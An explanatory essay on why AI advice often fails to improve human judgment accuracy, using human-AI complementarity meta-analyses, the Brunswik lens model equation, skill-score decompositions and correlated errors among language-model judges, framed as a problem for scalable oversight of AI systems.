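# Why extra AI advice often fails to improve the accuracy of human judgment

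## What counts as advice failing

In AI-assisted judgment, a person makes the decision with advice from an AI system. For example, a reviewer might have to decide whether an AI's answer to a factual question is correct. The reviewer reads some relevant documents, then sees that a second AI has checked the same answer and marked it wrong. The reviewer can adopt that verdict, ignore it, or let it shift a partly formed view.

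Psychologists who study judgment call the reviewer the *judge*. The *criterion* is the truth about what is being judged, here whether the answer is correct, and researchers score the judgment against it. A *cue* is any piece of evidence available to the judge, such as one of the documents or the second AI's verdict. *Advice* is a cue that is itself somebody's judgment about the same criterion.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study in which paid online raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The raters could search the web, and in some conditions they also saw what an AI fact-checker had found or concluded. Over 1,918 sentences, the average unaided rater was right 75.1% of the time and the fact-checker 87.7%. A rater who sees the fact-checker's verdict on every sentence could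 therefore score 87.7% by copying it, and should score slightly higher by also doing some research. The puzzle is that people so often score lower than they would by copying.

The puzzle matters in practice because the scene is a small case of *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human supervision, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Both definitions appear in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also suggest just covering many outputs. Many of the proposed methods give a human supervisor an AI-made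 aid, such as a critique of the answer or a debate between two models, so they only work if people benefit from AI advice.

### Three tests that come apart

Whether advice has failed depends on the yardstick, and discussions of the subject often slide between three of them.

Let H be the average performance of people alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of people with the AI's advice. Advice produces *augmentation* if people do better with it than without it (T > H), and *synergy* if they also do better than the AI alone (T > max(H, A)). Synergy is the harder test and implies augmentation. But augmentation is the relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*).

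Experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference. They used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained four more by always following it. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%, higher than either alone.

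The remaining measure is whether seeing an AI adviser's advice makes people more or less accurate in the cases where that advice is wrong. These cases matter most for an overseer, because when the adviser is right, copying its verdict would be enough. Average accuracy can hide the effect, since assistance can raise a person's overall accuracy while lowering it on exactly the items the adviser gets wrong (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*).

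The data that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* can be used to run all three tests on the same people. In seven medical datasets, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. The advice came from a real AI in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and from a simulated one in the other five. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

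| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with advice | AI wrong: clinician alone | AI wrong: clinician with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 73 | 66 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 33 | 29 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy video | 73 | 83 | 78 | 57 | 49 |
| Bowel inflammation, capsule video | 78 | 81 | 80 | 46 | 39 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83 | 80 | 84 | 73 | 63 |
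| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 52 | 42 |

Every row shows augmentation, and three also show synergy: the X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. Only the X-rays show better performance on the cases the AI got wrong, and that figure is based on 64 judgments. The colitis row is the most instructive because it shows a loss that an evaluation reporting only synergy would have missed. The clinicians beat both their own unaided score and the AI's overall, but they lost about ten points on the cases where the AI was wrong.

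Anyone who takes advice into account will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, so some loss of accuracy is expected on the cases the AI gets wrong. A clinician who ignored the AI completely would show no such loss. The loss therefore needs to be reported alongside the gain on the cases the AI gets right. In the bleeding study, accuracy fell from 57% to 49% on the cases the AI got wrong and rose from 76% to 84% on the cases it got right. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right far more often than not.

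Synergy can be calculated in the same way. The advised person's lead over the AI equals the number of AI errors that the person gets right minus the number of correct AI answers that the person gets wrong. In the bleeding study, the clinicians corrected 414 of the AI's errors but got 702 of its correct answers wrong, a net loss of 288 in 5,149 judgments, or between five and six percentage points. Most of the loss came from overrides, in which clinicians kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They did this 1,059 times and were right 410 times. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, synergy appears if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

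### What the meta-analyses found

Seven datasets from one field are not enough to establish how common each outcome is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have tried to find out with two meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many separate experiments.

Because one experiment measures accuracy and another error or quality, they convert every result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean performance with advice − mean performance of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

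The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. A g of 0.5 means a lead of half a standard deviation, or five percentage points if the standard deviation is ten. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation and the better of the person and the AI for synergy, so a negative g for synergy means that the combination did worse than its better member.

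The 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They come from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 because they reported performance for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI advice did better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the opening case.

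Few of those systems were generative, which left open whether modern language models would do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. A second analysis, published in October 2026, found a shortfall with generative AI too. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search and screen the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers under a preregistered plan. The agents kept 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set, with 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was g = 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 effects from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments out of 54 reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

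The pattern held despite a change of technology and an almost complete change of studies. Results vary much more than the averages suggest, though, and the most informative way to divide them is by whether people or the AI performed better alone. In the 2024 data, the combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The second situation was more common, and in the preprint's supplement Vaccaro and colleagues count the AI ahead in 249 of the 370 effects. The direction reverses for augmentation, the gain over people working alone, which was larger when the AI was ahead (0.74) than when people were (0.40). This reversal also appears in the 2026 analysis.

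Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at combining their judgment with the AI's because they know better when to trust their own answer. Their data cannot test this hypothesis directly. The data do rule out the idea that people just average their view with the AI's, since on that account the combination could never do better than both the person and the AI alone.

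The 2024 data also show a statistically significant difference in synergy between decision tasks and creation tasks. In decision tasks, where people choose among options or give a number, including when they check an AI's answer, synergy was negative (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effects the confidence interval included zero. Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence made no detectable difference in the 2024 data. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger augmentation, as was a division of labour between person and AI.

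### How much weight the averages can bear

The main reason for caution is that, in both analyses, more than 90% of the variation among effects reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling participants. An average over doctors, students and online workers doing unrelated tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the effect in any particular office or laboratory.

The synergy estimate for generative AI also has a narrow base. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 effects come with a measurement of the AI alone, and the experiments that include one may be unusual. The augmentation estimate has plenty of data, but smaller experiments report larger gains in both analyses, a common sign that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The true benefit over unaided people may therefore be somewhat lower. The splits by task and relative strength are exploratory because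 they test one feature at a time, and features overlap. In the 2026 data, for example, the AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks. The checks on the automated extraction are reassuring but small. The research team checked 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI auditor found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 ever told participants the right answer after a case. The typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials with no practice, so participants had hardly any chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Synergy looked somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback (0.12 against −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from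 zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally. This is a fair objection to reading the negative average as a fixed limit on human ability. The objection is weaker for oversight, because people who supervise an AI on questions they cannot check unaided will often not learn the right answer either.

### The sense in which advice fails

"AI advice often fails" is therefore a claim about the stricter standard, which compares advised people with the better of the person or the AI working alone. Advised people usually beat unaided people, but they often do worse than the AI that advised them, especially on decision tasks where the AI outperforms the person. Among the 315 effects in the 2024 data that came from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone in 175 and better in 140.

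Four faults could explain a disappointing result. The advice may be redundant, repeating what the judge's other cues already showed, which would explain a small gain over the unaided person but not a score below the AI's own. The judge may give the advice too little or too much weight on average. Or the average weight may be about right, but the judge follows the AI when it is wrong and overrules it when it is correct. Finally, the judge may treat similar evidence differently at different times, and this inconsistency may cancel out the accuracy gained from the advice.

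## The lens model and its equation

Redundant advice, a wrong average weight, misplaced trust and inconsistency can all produce the same disappointing accuracy score. The lens model, a method from the psychology of judgment, splits that score into parts. It compares how the available cues relate to the truth over many cases with how the same cues relate to the person's judgments.

### From perception to clinical judgment

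The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to explain perception. People infer the size or distance of an object from imperfect cues such as colour, clarity and the image on the retina. Brunswik compared this process to a lens, which brings rays that have spread out from an object back to a point. A single fact about the world likewise produces many scattered cues, which the judge combines into one judgment. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the analogy came from his colleague Fritz Heider. The measurement and the experiments were Brunswik's. Brunswik thought that errors come partly from the judge but mainly from the cues, which are unreliable even when used perfectly. A study of judgment therefore has to measure the environment as carefully as the person.

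In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinicians. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, which served as the criterion. Hammond calculated each clinician's *achievement* (ra), the correlation between the clinician's 78 estimates and the patients' IQ scores. Achievement would be 1 if the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the IQ scores and 0 if the two were unrelated. The median achievement was 0.47.

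That figure has at least two explanations. Inkblot responses may carry little information about intelligence, in which case nobody could have done much better with them, or they may carry plenty that the clinicians used badly. To investigate, Hammond also measured how strongly each of the four scores correlated with IQ, with the clinicians' estimates, and with the other scores.

All of this required the IQ results. Without a known criterion, researchers can describe how a person uses cues but can't tell whether the person uses them well.

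### Two regressions on the same cues

Multiple regression finds the set of weights on several cues that best predicts some outcome. A lens model analysis runs it twice on the same cues, X1 to Xk, first to predict the criterion (Ye) and then to predict the person's judgments (Ys):

Ye = be1·X1 + … + bek·Xk + ee

Ys = bs1·X1 + … + bsk·Xk + es

The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, meaning the judge. The weights in the first equation are the best ones for predicting the truth, and those in the second are the ones that best describe what the judge did. Each equation splits its outcome into a predicted part, written Ŷe or Ŷs, and a residual, ee or es, which the cues do not account for in a linear way. Four correlations follow:

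- *Predictability* (Re) is the correlation between the criterion and its predicted values. It is the ceiling for anyone who combines these cues linearly.
- *Consistency* (Rs) is the correlation between the judgments and their predicted values.
- *Matching* (G) is the correlation between the two sets of predicted values.
- *Residual agreement* (C) is the correlation between the two residuals.

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a first equation linking such quantities to achievement in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker reformulated it in the same year. Tucker's version takes only a few steps to derive. Rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a standard deviation of 1, which makes their correlation equal to their covariance. Then replace each with its two parts:

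ra = cov(Ŷe + ee, Ŷs + es) = cov(Ŷe, Ŷs) + cov(Ŷe, es) + cov(ee, Ŷs) + cov(ee, es)

The two middle terms are zero. A least-squares regression always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues in it, and therefore with any weighted sum of those cues, and both regressions use the same cues. Each remaining covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. On the rescaled measures, the predicted values have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the residuals have √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). So:

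ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any set of cases used to fit the two regressions, regardless of how the judge was thinking. The difficulties are in estimating and interpreting its terms.

Each person must judge many cases, because a regression with many cues and few cases fits noise. If judgments are random, the squared multiple correlation will on average equal the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. In one study reviewed in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), social workers predicted violence among 40 psychiatric inpatients from 19 cues. In a regression on all 19, someone answering at random would appear to have a consistency of about 0.7.

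The usual remedy is cross-validation, which fits the weights on some cases and tests them on others. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the equation to language models judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It reports cross-validated values of Re, Rs and G alongside the ordinary ones.

### Reading the terms

Suppose a reviewer rates the quality of many AI answers using two cues, how well documents support the answer and a second AI's score. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the cues are uncorrelated and that every variable has a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are 0.3 for document support and 0.7 for the AI's score. The reviewer's weights are 0.6 and 0.5, and C is zero.

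Predictability is then √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.76, consistency is √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78, and matching is 0.89. Multiplying the three gives an achievement of 0.53. The reviewer would have reached 0.70 by copying the AI's score. This is a small version of the puzzle in the previous section, and the equation shows where the loss occurs. Switching to the best weights would raise achievement to 0.59 if consistency stayed the same, while perfect consistency with the current weights would raise it to 0.68, still slightly below copying. The reviewer would need both the best weights and perfect consistency to reach the maximum of 0.76.

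The 0.68 is G·Re, the accuracy we would get by replacing the reviewer with the regression that describes the reviewer's judgments. This model applies the reviewer's own weights, good or bad, in exactly the same way every time. Its consistency is 1 and it has no residual, so the second half of the equation is zero and only G·Re remains. The model omits whatever the reviewer knew beyond the listed cues, but it also removes the reviewer's inconsistency. On average, such models have been more accurate than the people whose judgments they describe.

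Three of the four faults each correspond fairly directly to one term in the equation. Redundant advice is a cue that hardly raises Re. Giving advice the wrong average weight lowers G, and using it unsteadily lowers Rs. Using a cue in the wrong direction is an extreme case of poor matching. *Represented but misread* reports an example from a collection of short chats, in which the human messages contained more long words than the AI ones. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 12B tended to label messages with long words as AI-written. The correlation between word length and its answers rose from −0.04 before post-training to 0.24 after it.

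The equation has no separate term for trusting the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose the AI is reliable on history and poor on medicine, and the reviewer knows this and follows it only on history. A regression with one fixed weight for the AI treats these changes in reliance as departures from the reviewer's rule, so Rs falls. But the departures correlate with the truth, so C is positive. A reviewer who followed the AI only on medicine would show a similar fall in Rs but a negative C. The analyst therefore needs to read Rs and C together, or can add a cue for the combination of AI score and topic.

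C also reflects cues that the analyst left out. *You don't know what this means to me* shows this in experiments where people predicted which items they would later remember. People gave higher predictions to items with personal significance, and they did remember those items better. Adding personal significance to the list of cues reduced C, but adding familiarity from an earlier encounter did not.

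Consistency is a slightly misleading name for Rs, which measures how well a linear rule describes the judgments. Someone who applied a nonlinear rule with perfect regularity would score below 1, and so would someone who learned better weights halfway through the series. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object that the standard analysis cannot show when a person changed their use of the cues, because it estimates one set of weights for the whole series. This is a serious limitation for research on AI advice, since people's reliance on an adviser may well change as they get to know it. Presenting some cases twice helps, because it measures inconsistency without assuming any particular rule.

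### Averages from five decades of studies

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered the components from 78 works dating from 1954 to 2006. These works covered 259 judgment tasks, or "environments", with an average of 19 participants making 88 judgments each. In total, there were nearly 320,000 judgments. The figures here come from the 2007 working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

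Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and residual agreement at 0.05. Putting the means into the equation gives 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51 for the linear part and 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.02 for the rest, a total of 0.53. This is slightly below 0.55 because an average of products differs from a product of averages, particularly when the factors are correlated. Here, tasks with better matching also tended to have better consistency (a correlation of 0.42).

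Almost all of the average achievement therefore comes from the linear part, and the three factors reduce it by similar amounts. The linear part would have been 0.63 if people had matched the best weights perfectly but stayed as inconsistent as they were, and 0.64 if they had kept their own weights but applied them perfectly, so neither poor weighting nor inconsistency is the main fault on average.

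Mean achievement ranged from −0.06 to 1.00 across tasks and correlated most strongly with matching (0.77), followed by consistency (0.52) and predictability (0.40). The median for matching was 0.91, well above the mean, so people weighted the cues nearly correctly in most tasks and badly in a minority.

The low average for C is less certain, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero when an experimental paper gave no value. They considered this reasonable given how experimenters generate such data. C was higher where people would be expected to know things the analyst did not. It averaged 0.17 for experts compared with 0.03 for novices, and 0.13 where people had to work out the cues themselves compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them.

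Karelaia and Hogarth also caution that the 259 environments are far from a representative sample of the judgments people make. About four-fifths were laboratory tasks, and most gave participants a chance to learn over repeated blocks of trials. In the 67 environments without that chance, mean achievement was only 0.44. In *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, Esther Kaufmann and James Athanasou found a similar average of 0.42 across 43 tasks.

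Measurement error makes all of these correlations too low. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.51. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for this in 49 tasks from 31 studies, leaving out any study that gave participants feedback or a chance to learn.

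| Mean | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (ra) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Model of the judge (G·Re) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The corrected column depends on reliabilities that the team often had to assume. When a study gave no figure for its judges, they used 0.73 in medicine and 0.90 in education, psychology and miscellaneous fields. The correction also removes much of what Rs is supposed to measure, because a judge's reliability is the degree to which they give the same answer to the same case twice. The corrected figures therefore estimate the achievement of a hypothetical, perfectly consistent judge. They are the better guide to how much information people's judgments contain, but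 the uncorrected figures are the better guide to how people perform. Kaufmann and colleagues put the advantage of models over the people they describe at 0.23, but this compares a corrected 0.62 for the models with an uncorrected 0.39 for the people. Using the corrected 0.45 for the people gives 0.17.

### Is matching better than it looks?

Recent criticism has focused on G. The conventional method fits separate regressions for each participant, then correlates the predicted values. With limited data, each regression fits some noise, and two noisy sets of weights agree less than the true weights would. In *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model in the Context of Metamemory Judgments*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder conclude that this noise makes people's matching look worse than it is.

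Their remedy is a hierarchical model, which analyses all participants together and treats each person's weights as a variation on a group pattern. It pulls the estimates towards the group average, most strongly for people with little data. In *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* (Leipold, Bröder and Schnuerch, 2025), they tested it on simulated judges whose true matching they had set themselves. The hierarchical estimates came markedly closer to the truth than the conventional ones, especially when the analyst had made one of three mistakes that are easy to make in real studies: omitting a cue, missing an interaction between cues, or assuming a straight line where the relationship was curved.

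The averages in the table mostly come from the conventional method, so some of the apparent misweighting may be an artefact of estimation. The hierarchical approach pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, which can hide someone who really does weight the evidence unusually. That risk is acceptable when the question is about the typical adviser and the typical judge.

G can be high even when a judge weights the cues wrongly. For example, if two cues correlate at 0.9, and the best rule uses only the first while the judge uses only the second, G is still 0.9, and the judge loses little accuracy by ignoring the right cue. Castellan's *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (1973) examined the equation's statistical properties, and it and a later paper pointed out mathematical constraints on interpreting G. Karelaia and Hogarth found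 little sign that these constraints caused problems in their data, possibly because so many experiments used unrelated cues. An AI's verdict will often overlap with the evidence the reviewer has already read, so a high G in that setting does not prove that the reviewer gave the verdict the right weight.

### Errors that a correlation misses

Achievement is the correlation between judgments and the truth, so it measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Adding 20 points to every rating a reviewer gives would not change the reviewer's achievement. Neither would exaggerating the ratings by moving each one proportionally further from their average.

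To count these errors, forecasters use a *skill score*. It equals 1 minus the judge's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of somebody who gives the criterion's average every time. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than that constant guess. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1988 how to break it down. If ms and me are the averages of the judgments and the criterion, and ss and se their standard deviations, then:

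skill = ra² − (ra − ss/se)² − ((ms − me)/se)²

The last term, *unconditional bias*, is the penalty for judging too high or too low overall. The middle term, *conditional bias*, is the penalty for judgments that vary too much or too little given how accurate they are. It is zero when the spread of the judgments equals ra times the spread of the criterion, so less accurate judges should stay closer to the average. A judge with an achievement of 0.5 whose judgments vary as widely as the criterion has a skill of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, even with no unconditional bias. Halving the spread raises the skill to 0.25.

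Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, combined this breakdown with the lens model. They kept the two biases and matching, but split the other two components. They divided the environment's predictability into how predictable the event is and how faithfully the available information captures the relevant conditions. They divided the judge's consistency into how reliably the person takes in the information and how reliably they process it. Two forecasters may have the same Rs but need different help, because one misreads a chart while the other reads it correctly but wavers over what it implies.

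The biases matter for AI advice because advice can improve the correlation and still make the judgments worse. Suppose advice raises a person's achievement from 0.5 to 0.6 but also increases the spread of their judgments from half that of the criterion to the same as the criterion's. Skill then falls from 0.25 to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Even the skill score treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, which is wrong for a reviewer if passing a dangerous answer does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

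### Yes-or-no judgments

Many decisions in AI-assisted work have only two outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct. Correlations are harder to interpret here because they are no longer independent of bias. If 75% of answers are correct and a reviewer accepts 90%, the correlation between verdicts and truth cannot exceed 0.58, even if the reviewer never rejects a correct answer. Linear regression also fits such data poorly.

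In *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, Hamm and Yang (2016) compared four ways of obtaining the components from the same data. These include logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes, and confidence ratings, which turn a yes-or-no judgment into a graded one.

*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* used a logistic version of the equation to study how nurses assess patients' risk. The nurses judged some cases on paper and others as physical simulations of patients, and they were less accurate with the simulations. The paper attributes this loss to poorer matching, because the nurses answered repeated cases about as reliably in both settings but used the simulated patients' vital signs and symptoms less in line with what those signs predict. Experiments that give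 people a tidy written list of cues may therefore overestimate how well they would weight the same evidence at work.

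## How much advice can add when it rests on the same evidence

Redundancy is the only one of the four possible faults that lies in the evidence rather than in how the person uses it. If the second AI has read the same documents as the reviewer, its verdict may be accurate but add little to what the reviewer already knows. How much it adds depends on how accurate each source is and how closely the two agree.

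### The AI as a cue and as a second judge

A researcher can add an AI adviser to the lens model in two ways. The first is to treat the AI's verdict as another cue, alongside the documents. The verdict then gets a weight in both regressions and raises predictability (Re) if it adds information. The second is to treat the AI as another judge and fit a separate regression that predicts its verdicts from the same documents. The researcher can then compare the AI's weights with the person's and with the best weights.

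The lens model equation holds for any two of the three. For the person and the AI, it splits up ρ, the correlation between their judgments:

ρ = G·Rs·Ra + C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Ra²)

Ra is the AI's consistency, and G and C now compare the person with the AI instead of with the truth. Suppose G is 0.90, the reviewer's consistency (Rs) is 0.80, Ra is 0.95, and C is zero. Then ρ is 0.68. If Rs fell to 0.60, ρ would fall to 0.51, but only because the reviewer's judgments contained more noise. Low agreement between a person and an AI therefore doesn't by itself show that they know different things.

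Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, developed this approach for aviation. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003), Bisantz and Pritchett used a lens model with several judges to reanalyse an experiment on detecting aircraft collisions. They compared people's judgments with those of several algorithms that might trigger an automatic alert. The reanalysis reproduced the experiment's main effects and showed what information people had relied on and how their judgments resembled the algorithms'. This helps designers because an algorithm that uses information exactly as pilots do will mostly repeat their judgments, including their mistakes.

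In Seong and Bisantz's *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), participants identified aircraft with help from automated aids of varying quality. Those who also received information about the aid, based on a lens model, performed significantly better than the others and could compensate for a poor aid, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. A later chapter, *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), sets out the general framework, in which people make judgments alongside an automated aid and use its output as one cue. A related method, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, separately measures a person's accuracy, their interaction with an automated judge and their understanding of it.

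### The ceiling for two sources

The *validity* of a cue is its correlation with the criterion. Let r1 be the validity of everything the reviewer has read, treated as a single cue, and r2 the validity of the AI's verdict. If ρ is the correlation between these two cues, the best linear combination has a correlation R with the truth, where:

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

R is the predictability from the previous section, for two cues. As a running example, suppose the reviewer's evidence has a validity of 0.60 and the AI's verdict 0.70.

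| Correlation between the two (ρ) | Ceiling (R) | Gain over the person's evidence alone | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.703 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Rearranging the formula makes the last row easier to understand:

R² = r2² + (r1 − ρ·r2)² / (1 − ρ²)

The first term is what the AI achieves alone, and the second is what the person adds. If the person's evidence were useful only because it overlapped with the AI's verdict, its validity would be ρ·r2, so only validity above that amount counts as new. When ρ = r1/r2, which is 0.86 here, the reviewer adds nothing. The reviewer's evidence still has a validity of 0.60, but the AI's verdict already includes all of its predictive information.

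When ρ rises above 0.86, the ceiling rises again, reaching 0.73 at ρ = 0.95. The best rule then gives the reviewer's evidence a negative weight and uses it to subtract errors that the two sources share. A computer with enough past cases could use this rule, but a reviewer seems unlikely to mark an answer down because the documents support it.

In practice, ρ is unlikely to be close to zero, because two sources that both track the truth will correlate with each other. If their errors are unrelated, ρ equals r1·r2, or 0.42 in the example. The row for 0.4 therefore shows roughly what to expect from an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. To reach 0.92, the reviewer and the AI would have to capture different parts of the truth. This could happen if an answer's quality depends on both its sources and its arithmetic, and the reviewer checks the sources while the AI checks the arithmetic.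 At ρ = 0.8, the correlation between their errors is 0.67, so they share many of their mistakes.

The table also shows that redundancy can eliminate synergy while leaving some augmentation. Because the AI is the more accurate source here, a reviewer who combines the two perfectly always gains at least 0.10 over working alone, but overlap can remove the lead over the AI. If we swap the two validities so that the person is the better source, the AI adds nothing at ρ = 0.86, and both augmentation and synergy disappear.

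*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem without assuming that people combine evidence linearly. It defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss for someone who uses it optimally. The AI's *marginal value* is the value of the AI's and the person's information together minus the value of the person's information alone. For squared errors, value is the share of variance explained, which is R² in the linear example. In that example, the AI's verdict has a value of 0.49 by itself. Its marginal value is 0.49 when ρ = 0, 0.25 when ρ = 0.4 and 0.13 when ρ = 0.8.

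The marginal value of advice can also exceed its stand-alone value. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that a doctor will treat only above a certain level of confidence. The doctor's observations and the AI's analysis may each be too weak to justify treatment alone but strong enough together. In their model, overlap also appears to stay roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it draws on a fixed pool of sources. A more capable AI reading the same records would then be more accurate but no less redundant.

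### Asking several AIs

An overseer could respond to a disappointing ceiling by consulting more AIs. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between the *errors* of any two of them. If each adviser's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance:

σ²·(1 + (n−1)·ρ) / n

The average of m independent advisers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the n correlated ones are worth:

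m = n / (1 + (n−1)·ρ)

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits for sources with normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

At ρ = 0.6, two advisers are worth 1.25 independent ones, three are worth 1.36, ten are worth 1.56, and no number is worth more than 1.67. In the running example, if we treat each AI verdict as the truth plus an error, averaging ten AIs raises validity from 0.70 to 0.77, whereas ten with independent errors would reach 0.95. Combining one AI with the reviewer, who is less accurate, gives 0.78 if their errors are independent, so adding the reviewer helps about as much as adding nine more AIs.

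### How far language models share their errors

An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors still had an average correlation of 0.56, and 0.60 on a second dataset. Ten less accurate judges, made from five models with downloadable weights, shared far fewer errors.

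*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The table puts the results on a common scale, using the formula above for the forecasting models.

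| Advisers | Average error correlation | Number of independent advisers they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, preference judgments (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten open-weight judges, preference judgments (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three models, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

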